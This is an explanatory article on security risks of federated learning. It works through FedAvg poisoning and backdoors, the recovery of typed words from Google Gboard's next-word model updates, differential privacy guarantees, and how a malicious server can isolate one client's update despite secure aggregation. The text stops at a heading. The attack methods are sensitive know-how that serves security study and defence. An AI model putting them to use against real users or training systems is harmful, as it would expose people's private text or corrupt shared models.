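# Security risks of federated learning in real web applications

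## How a federated web application works and who can attack it

Federated learning trains one machine learning model on data that stay where people or organisations created them. A server sends the current model to many devices, each device trains it further on its own data, and the server combines the changes that come back. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google introduced the name and the standard method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) lists Google's Gboard keyboard, Apple's QuickType keyboard and Apple's "Hey Siri" voice classifier among the products that use it, along with proposals for fraud detection across banks and diagnosis across hospitals.

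Federated learning appeals to keyboard makers because people type passwords, web addresses and private messages into their keyboards. A company that only wants to predict the next word has good reason not to copy all of that into a data centre.

### One round on a phone keyboard

Suppose the company wants better next-word suggestions. Typed text already contains the correct predictions. If someone writes "see you at the station", then "station" is the correct prediction after the first four words. The app keeps a limited store of recent phrases on the phone. *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues, 2019) describes the system Google built for this kind of task. It works in rounds, and one round runs as follows.

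1. Phones that are idle, charging and on an unmetered network contact the server. Tens of thousands may announce themselves in one time window. The server picks a few hundred and tells the others when to try again.
2. The server sends each chosen phone, now a *client*, the current *global model* together with a plan that sets out what to compute.
3. The phone runs the plan on its stored phrases. Training nudges the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, so that it would have predicted the owner's own words a little better.
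4. The phone reports its *update*, the difference between the parameters it received and the parameters it ended with. The server ignores phones that report late, and abandons the round if too few report at all.
5. The server averages the updates and adds the result to the global model. The next round starts from there.

Avent and colleagues estimate that a typical training run takes 500 to 10,000 rounds over one to ten days. Users don't see the intermediate versions in action. When the engineers have a version they like, they test it, compare it with the old model on some phones and then release it in stages, so they can withdraw a visibly broken model. But the phones used for training have already received intermediate versions, so anyone who controls one of them has a recent copy of the model well before its release. A browser feature that ranks address bar suggestions could follow the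 same steps, with the browser in place of the keyboard app.

### FedAvg with three clients

The averaging rule in step 5 goes by the name of federated averaging, or FedAvg. Say that $K$ clients report in a round, that client $k$ trained on $n_k$ examples and ended with parameters $w_{t+1}^{k}$, and that $n$ is the total number of examples across those clients. The new global model is then

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^{k}$$

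The fractions add up to one, so the server can equally well work with the updates. If $\Delta_k = w_{t+1}^{k} - w_t$ is client $k$'s update, then

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\, \Delta_k$$

*Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses this second form and examines how well published attacks work under realistic conditions. A real model has many parameters, but the arithmetic is the same for each, so this example uses one parameter with a current value of 0.500.

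| Client | Examples | Weight | Update | Weighted update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0.1 | +0.10 | +0.010 |
| B | 300 | 0.3 | −0.02 | −0.006 |
| C | 600 | 0.6 | +0.04 | +0.024 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1.0 | | +0.028 |

The parameter moves from 0.500 to 0.528. An unweighted average would have moved it to 0.540, because it would have given A's 100 examples as much weight as C's 600.

If client A cheats and reports +5.00 where honest training gave +0.10, its weighted update becomes +0.500 and the parameter jumps to 1.018. The formula does not limit what one client can contribute. Client A can also lie about how much data it holds. The server never sees the examples, so unless the operator caps or ignores the reported count, a claim of 9,100 examples gives A 91 per cent of the weight. With several hundred clients in the round, A would have to exaggerate far more to get the same effect, and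 an operator who can inspect individual updates would probably notice the exaggeration.

### Cross-device and cross-silo

How much one dishonest client matters depends on how many other clients there are. Researchers distinguish *cross-device* federated learning, which runs among consumer devices, from *cross-silo* federated learning, which runs among a few organisations. According to Avent and colleagues, cross-device systems can have up to ten billion devices, while cross-silo systems usually have 2 to 100 clients.

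In a cross-device system, a single phone rarely takes part in training. If the server picks 500 phones in each round from ten million that are equally available, each phone has a one in 20,000 chance of being picked in a given round, and about a one in twenty chance of taking part even once over 1,000 rounds. An attacker therefore needs many phones, or many convincing imitations of phones. Chen and colleagues consider a smaller system, in which the server picks ten of 100 clients at random. For an attack that needs at least four malicious clients in a round, the attacker must control 71 of the 100 to be 99 per cent certain of having enough. Four in ten is a demanding requirement, and Avent and colleagues point to research in which a single poisoned update may be enough to plant hidden behaviour in a model. But the calculation shows how much an experiment overstates the attacker's power when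 it assumes a fixed number of malicious clients in every round.

The likely attackers here are device owners, people who run fake clients, and people who have infected many phones with malware. The operator has trouble identifying them because cross-device systems generally do not use client identifiers.

A cross-silo system, such as a group of banks training a shared fraud detector, is the opposite in most of these respects. The members know one another's identities and are almost always online. Most take part in every round, so a dishonest member can watch how the global model changes and adjust its next update. Members may also be business rivals, who have an incentive to learn about each other's customers or to contribute little while receiving the same model as everyone else. Outsiders are often less of a threat, because in many such projects only the participants receive the final model.

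### Points of attack along the data flow

The table follows the data from the user's device to the finished model.

| Point of attack | Who could be there | What they see | What they can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's device | The user, malware, a rival organisation taking part as a client | The data on that device, and the global model in each round it joins | The training data, the reported example count and the update |
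| Account system | Someone registering fake clients | The global model, whenever the server picks one of the fakes | The share of clients, and so of the average, under one person's control |
| Network | An outsider on the connection | With encryption, the timing and size of messages; without it, models and updates | With encryption, whether messages arrive; without it, their content |
| Server | The operator, an employee, an intruder | Every client's update, unless some further protection hides it | The choice of clients, the model they receive and the combined result |
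| Platform software | An outsider using a flaw, a supplier of tampered code | Whatever the flawed program can read, possibly including raw data and passwords | The code that runs on the server or on the clients |
| Released model | Anyone with the app or the web page | The model's answers, and its parameters if they extract them | Only the inputs they give it, which is enough to trigger hidden behaviour |

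Google wants phones to take part anonymously, so it cannot require a login to keep out fake clients. Bonawitz and colleagues instead use Android's remote attestation, which checks that a phone is a genuine device running the genuine app. They claim only some protection from this check, and their design does not cover content farms, where people steer a model with real, unmodified phones. *Project Florida* (2023) describes a platform that runs a similar check before a device may join. The platform supports Google's Play Integrity and Huawei's SysIntegrity out of the box, but its client library also comes in JavaScript. A developer who wants clients in ordinary web browsers would have to find another way to tell real clients from fake ones.

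On the network, encryption does most of the work, and Google's system encrypts all its traffic.

The server is the most powerful position in the table. An *honest-but-curious* server follows the protocol and reads whatever arrives, while a *malicious* server also departs from the protocol to learn more. Avent and colleagues explain that a malicious operator can create fake clients, or favour phones it has already compromised, until only one honest user remains among clients it controls. Bonawitz and colleagues make insider attacks harder by combining updates in memory and writing nothing to disk until the sum is complete, which leaves no log of individual updates for someone inside the data centre to steal. This does not restrain the company that runs the server, and McMahan and colleagues acknowledged from the start that users must still place some trust in it.

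The table includes platform software because an attacker may not need machine learning at all. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea et al., 2025), the attack taxonomy of the US standards institute NIST, notes that the damage from an attack can depend on weaknesses in the surrounding infrastructure as well as in the model. In a federated system, that infrastructure includes the library on every client and often a web dashboard for administrators.

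### Three kinds of harm

Attackers in these positions can cause three kinds of harm: they can expose people's data, corrupt the model, or take over the service or one of its machines. Keeping raw data on the device removes one serious risk, the theft of a central store of everyone's text, but it does not prevent any of the three harms by itself.

Exposed data come first because the promise of privacy is the usual reason for choosing federated learning. McMahan and colleagues argue that an update can never contain more information than the data behind it and will generally contain much less. The first claim is a mathematical fact, but it only sets an upper limit, and their footnote describes an update that still reveals a lot. In a simple model with one set of parameters per word, an update computed on all of a user's text is non-zero for exactly the words the user typed, so anyone who reads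 the update learns the user's vocabulary. McMahan and colleagues expect a sum of many updates to a denser network to be harder to attack, but still not safe.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, warns in *TechDispatch Federated Learning* (2025) against assuming that updates or finished models count as anonymous data. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues, 2025), a review of more than 200 papers, still states that updates "do not reflect private or personal information about the users", even though it lists gradient leakage among the known attacks a few pages earlier.

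Two attacks on data recur in this literature. In *gradient inversion*, an attacker reconstructs training data from a client's update. The attacker knows the model sent to the client and the update the client returned, and searches for inputs that would have produced that update. In *membership inference*, an attacker tries to determine whether a record they already have was in the training data. This can work because models often respond slightly differently to examples they were trained on. If the training data came from one clinic's patients, confirming that a person's record was included reveals something about that person's health.

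Keeping data local makes a corrupted model harder to prevent, if anything, because the operator cannot check the training examples for bad ones. *Poisoning* means corrupting the global model, either by adding false examples to an otherwise normal training process or by skipping the training and writing a harmful update directly, as client A did above. Avent and colleagues suspect that the direct method can be proved stronger but know of no formal proof.

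Some poisoning makes the model worse for everybody, which users and engineers tend to notice. Poisoning can also plant a *backdoor*, which is hidden behaviour that appears only on inputs the attacker chose. Avent and colleagues give the example of an image classifier that labels green cars as birds but handles other pictures normally. Its overall accuracy stays high, so tests before release may well miss the backdoor.

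The risk of an attacker taking over a machine depends little on where the data are stored. An attacker who can run code on the server controls the model sent to every client, and one who can run code on a client can read its raw data without having to reconstruct them. Federated learning also adds machines that could be attacked, because training runs on phones, in browsers or on partner organisations' computers instead of in one data centre.

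Operators can add three main protections. Secure aggregation should hide each client's update from the server, differential privacy should hide any one person's contribution from whoever sees the results, and trusted hardware should hide data from the machine's owner while it is being processed. All three mainly protect against data exposure. Differential privacy also caps the size of each update, which would have reduced the effect of client A's +5.00. Secure aggregation, however, would prevent the operator from noticing A's unusual update, because the operator would see only the sum.

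The available software reflects the same priorities. Chen and colleagues compared fourteen federated learning platforms and simulators, nine of them from industry. All fourteen offer FedAvg and at least one privacy technique, but eleven list no defence against poisoning. The comparison covers only what the software provides, and an operator may well run further checks. But a developer who installs one of those eleven and changes nothing gets the plain weighted average that client A exploited.

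## Google's keyboard: recovering typed text from one phone's update

McMahan and colleagues warned in 2016 that an update to a very simple word model can reveal every word its owner typed. Suliman and Leith (2022), in *Two Models are Better than One*, showed that the same is true of a model in daily use. They extracted the next-word model from Gboard, Google's Android keyboard with more than five billion downloads, and trained it on short text messages as a phone would. They recovered the words from the resulting update with high accuracy, and often recovered whole sentences. The danger to Gboard's users depends on who can read a single phone's update, and that has changed since 2022.

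### The next-word model

Gboard's model has a fixed vocabulary of 9,502 entries, including a marker for the start of a sentence and one entry for all unknown words. It turns each typed word into a list of 96 numbers and feeds the list to an LSTM with 670 units, a neural network that reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a memory of earlier items. The last layer uses the LSTM's output to compute a score for each vocabulary entry, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The keyboard suggests the words with the highest probabilities.

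For each vocabulary entry, the last layer also holds a *bias*, a number it adds to that word's score regardless of context. The attack can recover the typed words from these 9,502 biases alone.

The attacker is an honest-but-curious server. It has the model's design, the parameters $\theta_0$ it sent to the phone, and the phone's parameters $\theta_1$ after training on one user's text. Every federated server that receives readable updates has this information, so the attack requires no change to the protocol.

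### Recovering the words

Suppose that the user typed word $i^*$, and that the model had given each word $k$ a score $z_k$ and therefore a probability

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The training loss is $J = -\log p_{i^*}$, which is large when the model gave the typed word a low probability. To reduce the loss, the phone computes its gradient, which measures how fast the loss rises as each parameter increases. For the biases the result is simple:

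$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial b_k} = \begin{cases} p_k - 1 & \text{if } k = i^* \\ p_k & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Probabilities lie between zero and one, so the gradient is negative for the typed word and positive for every other word. These signs match the goal of training, which is to raise the typed word's score and lower the rest. The observation, which Suliman and Leith credit to earlier work on images, is especially useful against a keyboard model because the correct outputs are the user's own words.

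Over a longer text the gradients add up. If the text contains $T$ predictions and the user typed word $k$ a total of $c_k$ times, then

$$\frac{\partial J_{1:T}}{\partial b_k} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} p_{t,k} - c_k$$

For a word the user never typed, $c_k$ is zero and the gradient is always positive, so the attack produces no false words unless someone adds noise. It can, however, miss a common word. If the model gives "the" a probability of 3 per cent at each of 100 positions and the user typed it only twice, the gradient is 3 − 2 = +1, and "the" looks like a word the user never typed. The attack seldom misses rare words in this way, and rare words usually reveal more.

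Suliman and Leith give the example "learning online is not so private", with one pass of training and a learning rate of 0.001. The learning rate, $\eta$, sets the size of the training step:

$$\theta_1 = \theta_0 - \eta \nabla \ell(\theta_0)$$

The table compares the changes they report with the changes this rule implies. The middle column shows the probability implied by each reported size, added up over all the predictions in the sentence.

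| Word | Reported change in bias | Implied total probability | Change by the update rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| learning | −0.000995 | 0.0048 | +0.000995 |
| online | −0.000994 | 0.0058 | +0.000994 |
| is | −0.000998 | 0.0021 | +0.000998 |
| not | −0.000994 | 0.0059 | +0.000994 |
| so | −0.000997 | 0.0034 | +0.000997 |
| private | −0.000995 | 0.0048 | +0.000995 |

The reported bias changes match the derivation in size but have the opposite sign. The gradient for "private" is 0.0048 − 1 = −0.9952. Training subtracts 0.001 times this number, so the bias should rise by 0.000995. Suliman and Leith report a fall, and their written procedure collects the negative entries of $\theta_1 - \theta_0$. They probably subtracted in the opposite order, because $\theta_0 - \theta_1$ is negative for typed words. Suliman, Leith and Halimi look for negative *gradients* in the 2023 follow-up, *Re-evaluating the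 Privacy Benefit of Federated Learning*, which is consistent with this explanation.

The slip does not weaken the attack, because the typed words still have one sign and all other words have the opposite sign. But anyone who followed the printed procedure literally would collect the 9,496 entries the user did not type.

The changes also differ greatly in size. Because the probabilities add up to one, the changes across the whole vocabulary add up to zero. The six typed words rise by about 0.006 in total, so the other 9,496 entries fall by the same total, or about 0.0000006 each. A typed word therefore changes about 1,600 times as much as the average untyped word.

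### Recovering the order

A list of words can be sensitive even when their order is unknown. Suliman and Leith point to surveillance systems that search messages for keywords. To reconstruct whole sentences, the researchers use the updated model, which gives higher probabilities to the sentences it has just trained on.

The attack starts with the sentence marker and one recovered word. It then adds whichever recovered word has the highest probability of coming next under the updated model, and repeats this until the sentence is complete. Doing this from each recovered word gives one candidate sentence per word, far more than the user typed, so the attack also needs a way to pick out the real ones.

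They use *log-perplexity*, which adds up $-\log p$ over the words of a sentence and is low when the model predicts the sentence well. If $PP_{\theta}$ is a sentence's log-perplexity under parameters $\theta$, its score is

$$\text{Score} = \frac{PP_{\theta_0} - PP_{\theta_1}}{PP_{\theta_0}}$$

Suppose that "see you tomorrow then" has a log-perplexity of 12 before training and 11 afterwards, while "dentist moved my appointment" falls from 30 to 12. The scores are 0.08 and 0.60. The large improvement on the second sentence suggests that it was in the training data. The model already predicted the first sentence fairly well, so the small improvement is little evidence either way.

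Suliman and Leith keep as many top-scoring sentences as the training set contained. A real server using FedAvg would know roughly what that number is, because clients report how many examples they trained on.

General gradient inversion did much worse on the same kind of text, because it improves its guess by small adjustments. These work for pixels, but there is nothing halfway between two words. After 1,000 adjustments, the method reconstructed "how are you" as "how are venue". With two sentences and 1,500 adjustments, it produced "how are sure cow" and "haha where are Tell van".

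### Results and limits

Suliman and Leith tested sets of 16, 32, 64, 128 and 256 sentences from a collection of American text messages. They measured word recovery with the F1 score, which combines the share of recovered words that are correct with the share of typed words that the attack finds. The score stayed high for all five sizes and hardly changed when the phone trained in mini-batches of 32 sentences or went over its data many times. This follows from the derivation, in which each training step lowers the bias of every word that the user never typed. The score fell short of its maximum mainly because the attack can only return the "unknown" entry for a name or slang word that is missing from the model's vocabulary.

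Sentence recovery depended much more on the training. It improved as the number of passes rose from 50 to 100 and then to 1,000, because the model fitted the user's sentences more closely. Those numbers are high for a phone keyboard. The algorithm that Google later published for Gboard makes a single pass over each phone's data. After one pass, Suliman and Leith could sometimes reconstruct sentences well if they multiplied the change in every parameter by the same number, greater than one, and added the result to the old parameters. This has the same effect as a larger training step, and the attacker can do it after the update has arrived. For a keyboard that trains as Google describes, the evidence is therefore strong for word recovery and more mixed for sentence recovery.

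Suliman and Leith also tested whether adding random noise on the phone would protect against the attack. When the phone added noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 or more at every training step, the basic attack returned many false words. In one test with 256 sentences and 1,000 passes, it returned about 600 words, of which only about 300 were real. But the update contained larger changes for the real words than for the false ones. By discarding the small changes, they got results close to the noise-free ones even with a standard deviation of 0.1. The learning rate scales down this noise, so each step adds noise of only 0.0001 to a parameter.

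Adding noise once, to the finished parameters, worked better. Noise of 0.01 or more prevented word recovery even after many passes. After one full-batch step, the words could be recovered only if the noise was no more than about 0.0001. The six-word example shows why. Noise of 0.0001 gives nearly half of the untyped words the wrong sign but moves almost none of them by as much as 0.0005, so the typed words still stand out at about 0.001. Noise of 0.001 would raise roughly 1,500 untyped words as far as the typed ones.

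Suliman and Leith conclude that differential privacy is not an effective countermeasure, because enough noise to stop the attack also ruins the model. Their experiment supports this conclusion only for added noise, not for a complete differentially private system, because they did not limit the size of the updates before adding noise or calculate a formal guarantee.

The researchers also used only simulated updates, and they neither intercepted users' traffic nor had access to Google's servers. Every test sentence had four words, to match the average length in Gboard's training data. Longer sentences would give the reconstruction more chances for error. The limited vocabulary gives users some protection, since unusual surnames and most passwords would appear only as "unknown". These limits cast little doubt on the word recovery, which follows from the arithmetic. The main uncertainty is whether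 anyone at Google could obtain a single phone's update.

### Google's account of its server

Google published two papers on Gboard's protections in 2023. Neither cites the attack, but both describe the access it would need. *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (Zhang, Ramage and colleagues, 2023) reports that a team separate from the keyboard team runs the federated learning service. According to the paper, the service adds up the updates immediately, keeps no log of individual ones and gives nobody access to them. Google enforces this with access lists, code reviews and a rule that more than one person must approve sensitive actions. These are sensible controls against a curious employee, but users have to trust that Google applies them.

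Secure aggregation, which should let the server see only the sum of the updates, would depend less on such promises. Suliman and Leith knew of no real deployment in 2022. By June 2023 Google had used it to train and launch two models, a small one for English that helps decide when to correct a keystroke and a next-word model for US English. In *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) describe more than twenty language models. Only the next-word models for US English and for Spanish in Spain used secure aggregation, which they found notably slower. For most of Gboard's language models, then, Google's own access policy was still the main protection against Google seeing individual updates.

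Suliman and colleagues also examined whether Google could connect an update to a person. Zhang and colleagues state that the token a phone sends to prove it is genuine contains no device identifiers, and that the service discards IP addresses before aggregation. Suliman and colleagues monitored the traffic of their own test phone, a Pixel 4a, and found that the data it sent to prove it was genuine included randomly generated folder names, which could identify the phone. Separate telemetry recorded Gboard's training activity together with the phone's Android ID, a number that Google can link to the owner's account. The researchers could not see what Google kept, so they showed only that identification was possible.

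They also argue that if users must trust the server anyway, Google could collect the text, hold it briefly in memory, train on it and delete it, and users would have much the same privacy. This is hard to dispute for an unprotected next-word update, which reveals most of the vocabulary of the text it was trained on. The argument is weaker when a technical barrier stops the server from reading individual updates.

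One of their suggestions, removing the bias from the last layer, is easy to implement. In their tests, this made word recovery much harder when the server had access only to the sum of many clients' updates. Summing gave hardly any protection when the bias was left in.

### How clipping and noise protect the finished model

Differential privacy addresses a different danger, that someone extracts a user's text from the finished model. McMahan, Xu and Zhang (2024), in *A Hassle-free Algorithm for Private Learning in Practice*, give the standard definition. A randomised training procedure $\mathcal{M}$ satisfies $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differential privacy if, for every set of possible results $\mathcal{S}$ and any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ only in one device's contribution,

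$$\Pr[\mathcal{M}(D) \in \mathcal{S}] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[\mathcal{M}(D') \in \mathcal{S}] + \delta$$

The finished model should look much the same whether or not a particular phone took part. With $\varepsilon = 1$, one phone's data can make a given result at most about 2.7 times as likely, apart from the small allowance $\delta$. Smaller values of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ give stronger guarantees.

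Gboard's training achieves this by clipping and noise:

1. The phone computes its update $\Delta$ and measures its length $\lVert\Delta\rVert$, the square root of the sum of its squared entries.
2. If the length exceeds a limit $C$, the phone shrinks the whole update to that length: $\Delta' = \Delta \cdot \min(1, C/\lVert\Delta\rVert)$.
3. The server adds up the clipped updates.
4. The server adds random noise with standard deviation $zC$ to each parameter of the sum, where $z$ is the *noise multiplier*.
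5. The server divides the result by the number of phones and uses it to change the global model.

Clipping limits what any one phone can contribute, and the noise hides a contribution of that size. In the earlier FedAvg example, a limit of 0.20 would have reduced client A's false update from +5.00 to +0.20. Client A would gain nothing by exaggerating its example count, since every phone has equal weight in step 5. But in Google's algorithm the phone does the clipping, so a dishonest client could skip it unless the server checked.

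For the British English model, Xu and colleagues used a noise multiplier of 7 with 6,500 phones per round and found that 5 was a suitable clipping limit. If the server added fresh noise in each round, the noise on each parameter of the sum would have a standard deviation of 35. Dividing by 6,500 gives about 0.0054, which is seven times the largest change that one phone could make to the average.

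A phone that takes part repeatedly reveals a little more each time. Gboard therefore uses DP-FTRL, a method that coordinates the noise across rounds so that later noise partly cancels earlier noise. A timer on each phone also makes it wait, usually two to six days, before taking part again.

Google states most of its guarantees on another scale, zero-concentrated differential privacy, where a smaller $\rho$ means stronger protection. Its first formal guarantee for Gboard, for a Spanish model in February 2022, was $\rho = 0.81$, equivalent to $\varepsilon = 8.9$ with $\delta = 10^{-10}$. Xu and colleagues give these figures for some of the next-word models that followed:

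| Model | Estimated phones (millions) | Rounds | Most rounds for one phone | $\rho$ | Secure aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese, Portugal | 0.83 | 530 | 8 | 1.86 | No |
| English, US | 13 | 2,800 | 7 | 1.31 | No |
| German, Germany | 3.24 | 930 | 4 | 0.48 | No |
| Portuguese, Brazil | 16.6 | 3,600 | 3 | 0.45 | No |
| Spanish, Spain | 4.21 | 1,750 | 4 | 0.52 | Yes |
| English, US | 15 | 1,360 | 2 | 0.25 | Yes |

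Strong guarantees are harder to achieve with small populations because the server has to select the same phones more often. The second US English model has a better $\rho$ largely because its training used fewer rounds and a longer wait between each phone's turns. Secure aggregation does not affect $\rho$.

Xu and Zhang (2024) report in *Advances in private training for production on-device language models* that Gboard had more than 30 such models by February 2024, with $\varepsilon$ between 0.994 and 13.69. They call values around 10 reasonable and values around 1 strong. Because $\varepsilon$ is an exponent, the definition allows one phone's data to make a result up to 2.7 times as likely at 0.994, and up to about 880,000 times as likely at 13.69. Xu and Zhang cite audits suggesting that real models leak less than these worst-case limits, but a guarantee at the upper end rules out very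 little by itself.

### Why the guarantee does not cover a single update

All the figures above describe the trained model. The server adds the noise in step 4, so without secure aggregation it can see each update without noise after step 2. Clipping doesn't help either, because it shrinks every entry by the same factor and leaves the signs unchanged. Suliman and Leith's word recovery would work just as well on a clipped update. A model can therefore have an excellent $\varepsilon$ even if the server could have read the words behind every update.

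Adding the noise on the phone would remedy this but reduce accuracy far more. The table uses the British English settings and again assumes fresh noise in each round.

| Where the noise comes from | Noise on one update when it reaches the server | Noise in the average of 6,500 updates |
|---|---|---|
| The server, once | 0 | 0.0054 |
| Each phone, in full | 35 | 0.43 |
| Each phone, a small share | 0.43 | 0.0054 |

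If each phone adds the full amount of noise, users don't have to trust anyone, but the average ends up with about 80 times as much noise as it would if the noise were added only once, because the noise from 6,500 phones only partly cancels out. Eichner, Ramage and colleagues (2024) write in *Confidential Federated Computations* that a basic system requires either adding excessive noise on every device or trusting the provider to be honest.

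In *distributed* differential privacy, each phone adds only a share of the noise, and the total is the same as if the server had added it. But one share is less than a tenth of the clipping limit, so the formal protection for a single update is weak, and the method relies on secure aggregation to keep the server from seeing individual updates. Zhang and colleagues describe the US English launch of June 2023 as combining server noise with "SecAgg/DDP" (secure aggregation and distributed differential privacy). Xu and colleagues, in the technical account of the same model, say that they did not add noise on the phones, so secure aggregation alone hid the individual updates.

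### Gboard in 2025 and 2026

In July 2025, Xu and Zhang reported in *Synthetic and federated* that every production Gboard language model trained on user data had a differential privacy guarantee. Google had replaced all the older models without one. It had also adopted a newer way of coordinating the noise, which McMahan, Xu and Zhang had designed to use less memory and work better when engineers misjudge the length of training. But Xu and Zhang still describe the system as one "with a trusted server", so the noise protected the finished model rather than individual updates.

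Google was already using a different design to discover new words. InfoQ (2025) reported in March that Gboard did this in more than 900 languages using protected processors called trusted execution environments. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google has since extended the approach to training Gboard's language models. The phone now encrypts and uploads its training data instead of computing an update, and the protected processors do the training and clipping and add the noise. A public log lists the programs that may process the data, so outsiders can check the privacy rules as well as the claimed $\rho$.

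Daly and colleagues acknowledge that in the older system the server "could directly access client uploads" unless secure aggregation or a similar technique prevented it. They report that in the new system all the data are available before training begins, so the server can spread each phone's turns evenly. In an English model, this cut the maximum number of rounds any phone took part in from eight to three over 5,000 rounds. In a live test with 3.5 million devices in each group, a new English model reached $\rho = 0.215$, against 0.641 for the existing production model, and people typed equally well with both. Training took three weeks instead of two months. Daly and colleagues give detailed results only for English and Japanese, so it is unclear how many of Gboard's other models have moved to the new system.

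When a model is trained this way, the server in Suliman and Leith's attack has no update to read. The training also no longer fits the usual description of federated learning, in which the training data stay on the device. In 2024 Google had already proposed a new definition based on the user's control over the data rather than on where the computation happens. Users now depend on the protected processors instead of on Google's access policy. Eichner and colleagues, who designed the underlying system, say its protections do not cover physical attacks, flaws in the processor, or leaks through timing or memory patterns. The decryption keys expire, which limits how long an upload is at risk, but an attacker who broke the protection before then would get the training text itself, without having to reconstruct it from an update.

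## A dishonest server against secure aggregation

Suliman and Leith's attack on Gboard needs an individual phone's update, which secure aggregation should hide from the server. The standard protocol, which Google researchers published in 2017, masks each update with random numbers that cancel out in the total. But the server sends clients the model they use to compute their updates, and it usually decides which clients take part. A malicious server can use either power to extract one person's data without breaking the cryptography.

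### How the masks work

Suppose clients A, B and C hold the updates 3, 5 and 7. Results wrap around as on a two-digit counter, which returns to 00 after 99. Each pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, or mask: 40 for A and B, 25 for A and C, and 62 for B and C. One client in each pair adds the mask to its update, and the other subtracts it.

| Client | Update | Masks | Number sent to the server |
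|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | +40 +25 | 68 |
| B | 5 | −40 +62 | 27 |
| C | 7 | −25 −62 | 20 |
| Total | 15 | 0 | 115, which counts as 15 |

The server learns that the total is 15. It can't work back from A's 68 to A's 3, because any possible update could produce 68 with some choice of masks, and every choice of masks is equally likely.

A real client rounds each parameter of its update to a whole number and masks them all. *Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data* (2026) uses a counter with $2^{32}$ values instead of 100. To avoid exchanging millions of masks, each pair shares one short secret $s_{i,j}$ and expands it with a pseudorandom generator $G$. Client $i$ with update $v_i$ then sends

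$$y_i = v_i + \sum_{j>i} G(s_{i,j}) - \sum_{j<i} G(s_{j,i})$$

Phones often lose their connection partway through a round. If C disappears after the clients have agreed on the masks, the server receives only 68 and 27. These add up to 95 instead of 8, because the masks 25 and 62 are still in the sum. To prepare for this, each client splits its secret into shares and gives them to the other clients. A large enough group of clients can reconstruct the secret, while a smaller group learns nothing about it. The server collects shares of C's secret from the remaining clients, works out the two leftover masks and subtracts them.

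*FederBoost* (2020) explains that a malicious server could abuse this repair by claiming that C dropped out when C's number had arrived. Once the others helped it recover 25 and 62, the server could compute 20 + 25 + 62 = 107 and get C's update, 7. Each client therefore also adds its own mask and distributes shares of it. If C's own mask is 51, C sends 71 instead of 20. The server may ask for C's pairwise masks if C dropped out, or for C's own mask if C did not, and an honest client never helps with both. A server that lied about C would get 58 and could not remove the 51.

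All this depends on having enough honest clients. If the server controls A and B, it can subtract their 3 and 5 from the total. According to *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* (Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese, 2021), the 2017 protocol can tolerate just under a third of the clients being dishonest when the server is malicious too. Clients also need a trustworthy directory of one another's public keys, or the server could invent the other participants. For Google's Gboard, Zhang and colleagues claim protection only against an honest-but-curious server, with enough honest participants and a correctly implemented key exchange.

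### Different models for different clients

Pasquini and colleagues' attack works even if every client is honest and the key directory is sound. The security proof for secure aggregation guarantees that the server learns nothing about the inputs except what their sum reveals, but it does not cover how those inputs are produced. In federated learning, each input is an update to a model that the server has just sent, so the server can influence the inputs before the clients mask them.

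Suppose the server sends C the real model, and sends A and B a model that training cannot change, whatever data they hold. Their updates are then 0 and 0 instead of 3 and 5. All three clients mask their updates correctly, the masks cancel as intended, and the server receives 0 + 0 + 7 = 7, which is C's update. The result would be the same with 10,000 clients, because the other 9,999 would contribute zero.

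To build such a model, the server can use a common component of neural networks, the ReLU function, which turns every negative number into zero. A simple layer computes

$$\ell(x) = \max(0,\ \theta x + b)$$

With $\theta = 0$ and $b = -1$, the output is zero for every input $x$. It stays zero if $\theta$ or $b$ changes slightly, so the gradient is zero and training doesn't change either parameter. In many networks, the server only has to set these values in the first layer or the layers that rescale intermediate results. Pasquini and colleagues also give a construction for networks without ReLU.

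They cannot suppress the last layer's biases, which Suliman and Leith used to recover words from Gboard. On a keyboard model, that part of C's update would remain mixed with everyone else's, while the rest would arrive unmixed. Pasquini and colleagues worked with images and did not test a keyboard model. They show pictures reconstructed from isolated updates by ordinary gradient inversion, but give no success rate. The isolation follows from the arithmetic, but how much the server can then reconstruct depends on the model and on the amount of data used to compute the update.

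A and B can easily notice this *gradient suppression* attack, because an all-zero update almost never occurs in honest training. C, the victim, receives a normal model and sees nothing unusual.

Pasquini and colleagues therefore devised a less conspicuous attack, the *canary gradient*, which reveals whether C's current batch has some property, such as containing a certain photograph. The server trains C's model so that two chosen parameters have a non-zero gradient only when the photograph is present. It disables only those two parameters in everyone else's model, so the corresponding two entries in the sum come from C alone.

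The researchers tested this on ResNet-20, an image classifier in which two parameters are about 0.0007 per cent of the total. They paired three public image collections in six ways, using one as the client's data and the other to train the detector. For each setting, they chose 50 target images and compared batches with and without each target. The detector never missed a target. Its accuracy was about 99 per cent for batches of up to 128 images and above 96 per cent in the worst case. With FedAvg, where several local training steps might have overwritten the detector, accuracy was still about 97 per cent.

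These tests used equal numbers of batches with and without the target photograph, so with no misses, 99 per cent accuracy means a false alarm in about 2 per cent of the batches without it. If a server checked 1,000 people and only one had the photograph, the server would get about 20 false alarms along with the correct match. The attack is better suited to confirming a suspicion about one person than to searching a population.

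### Filling the round with fake clients

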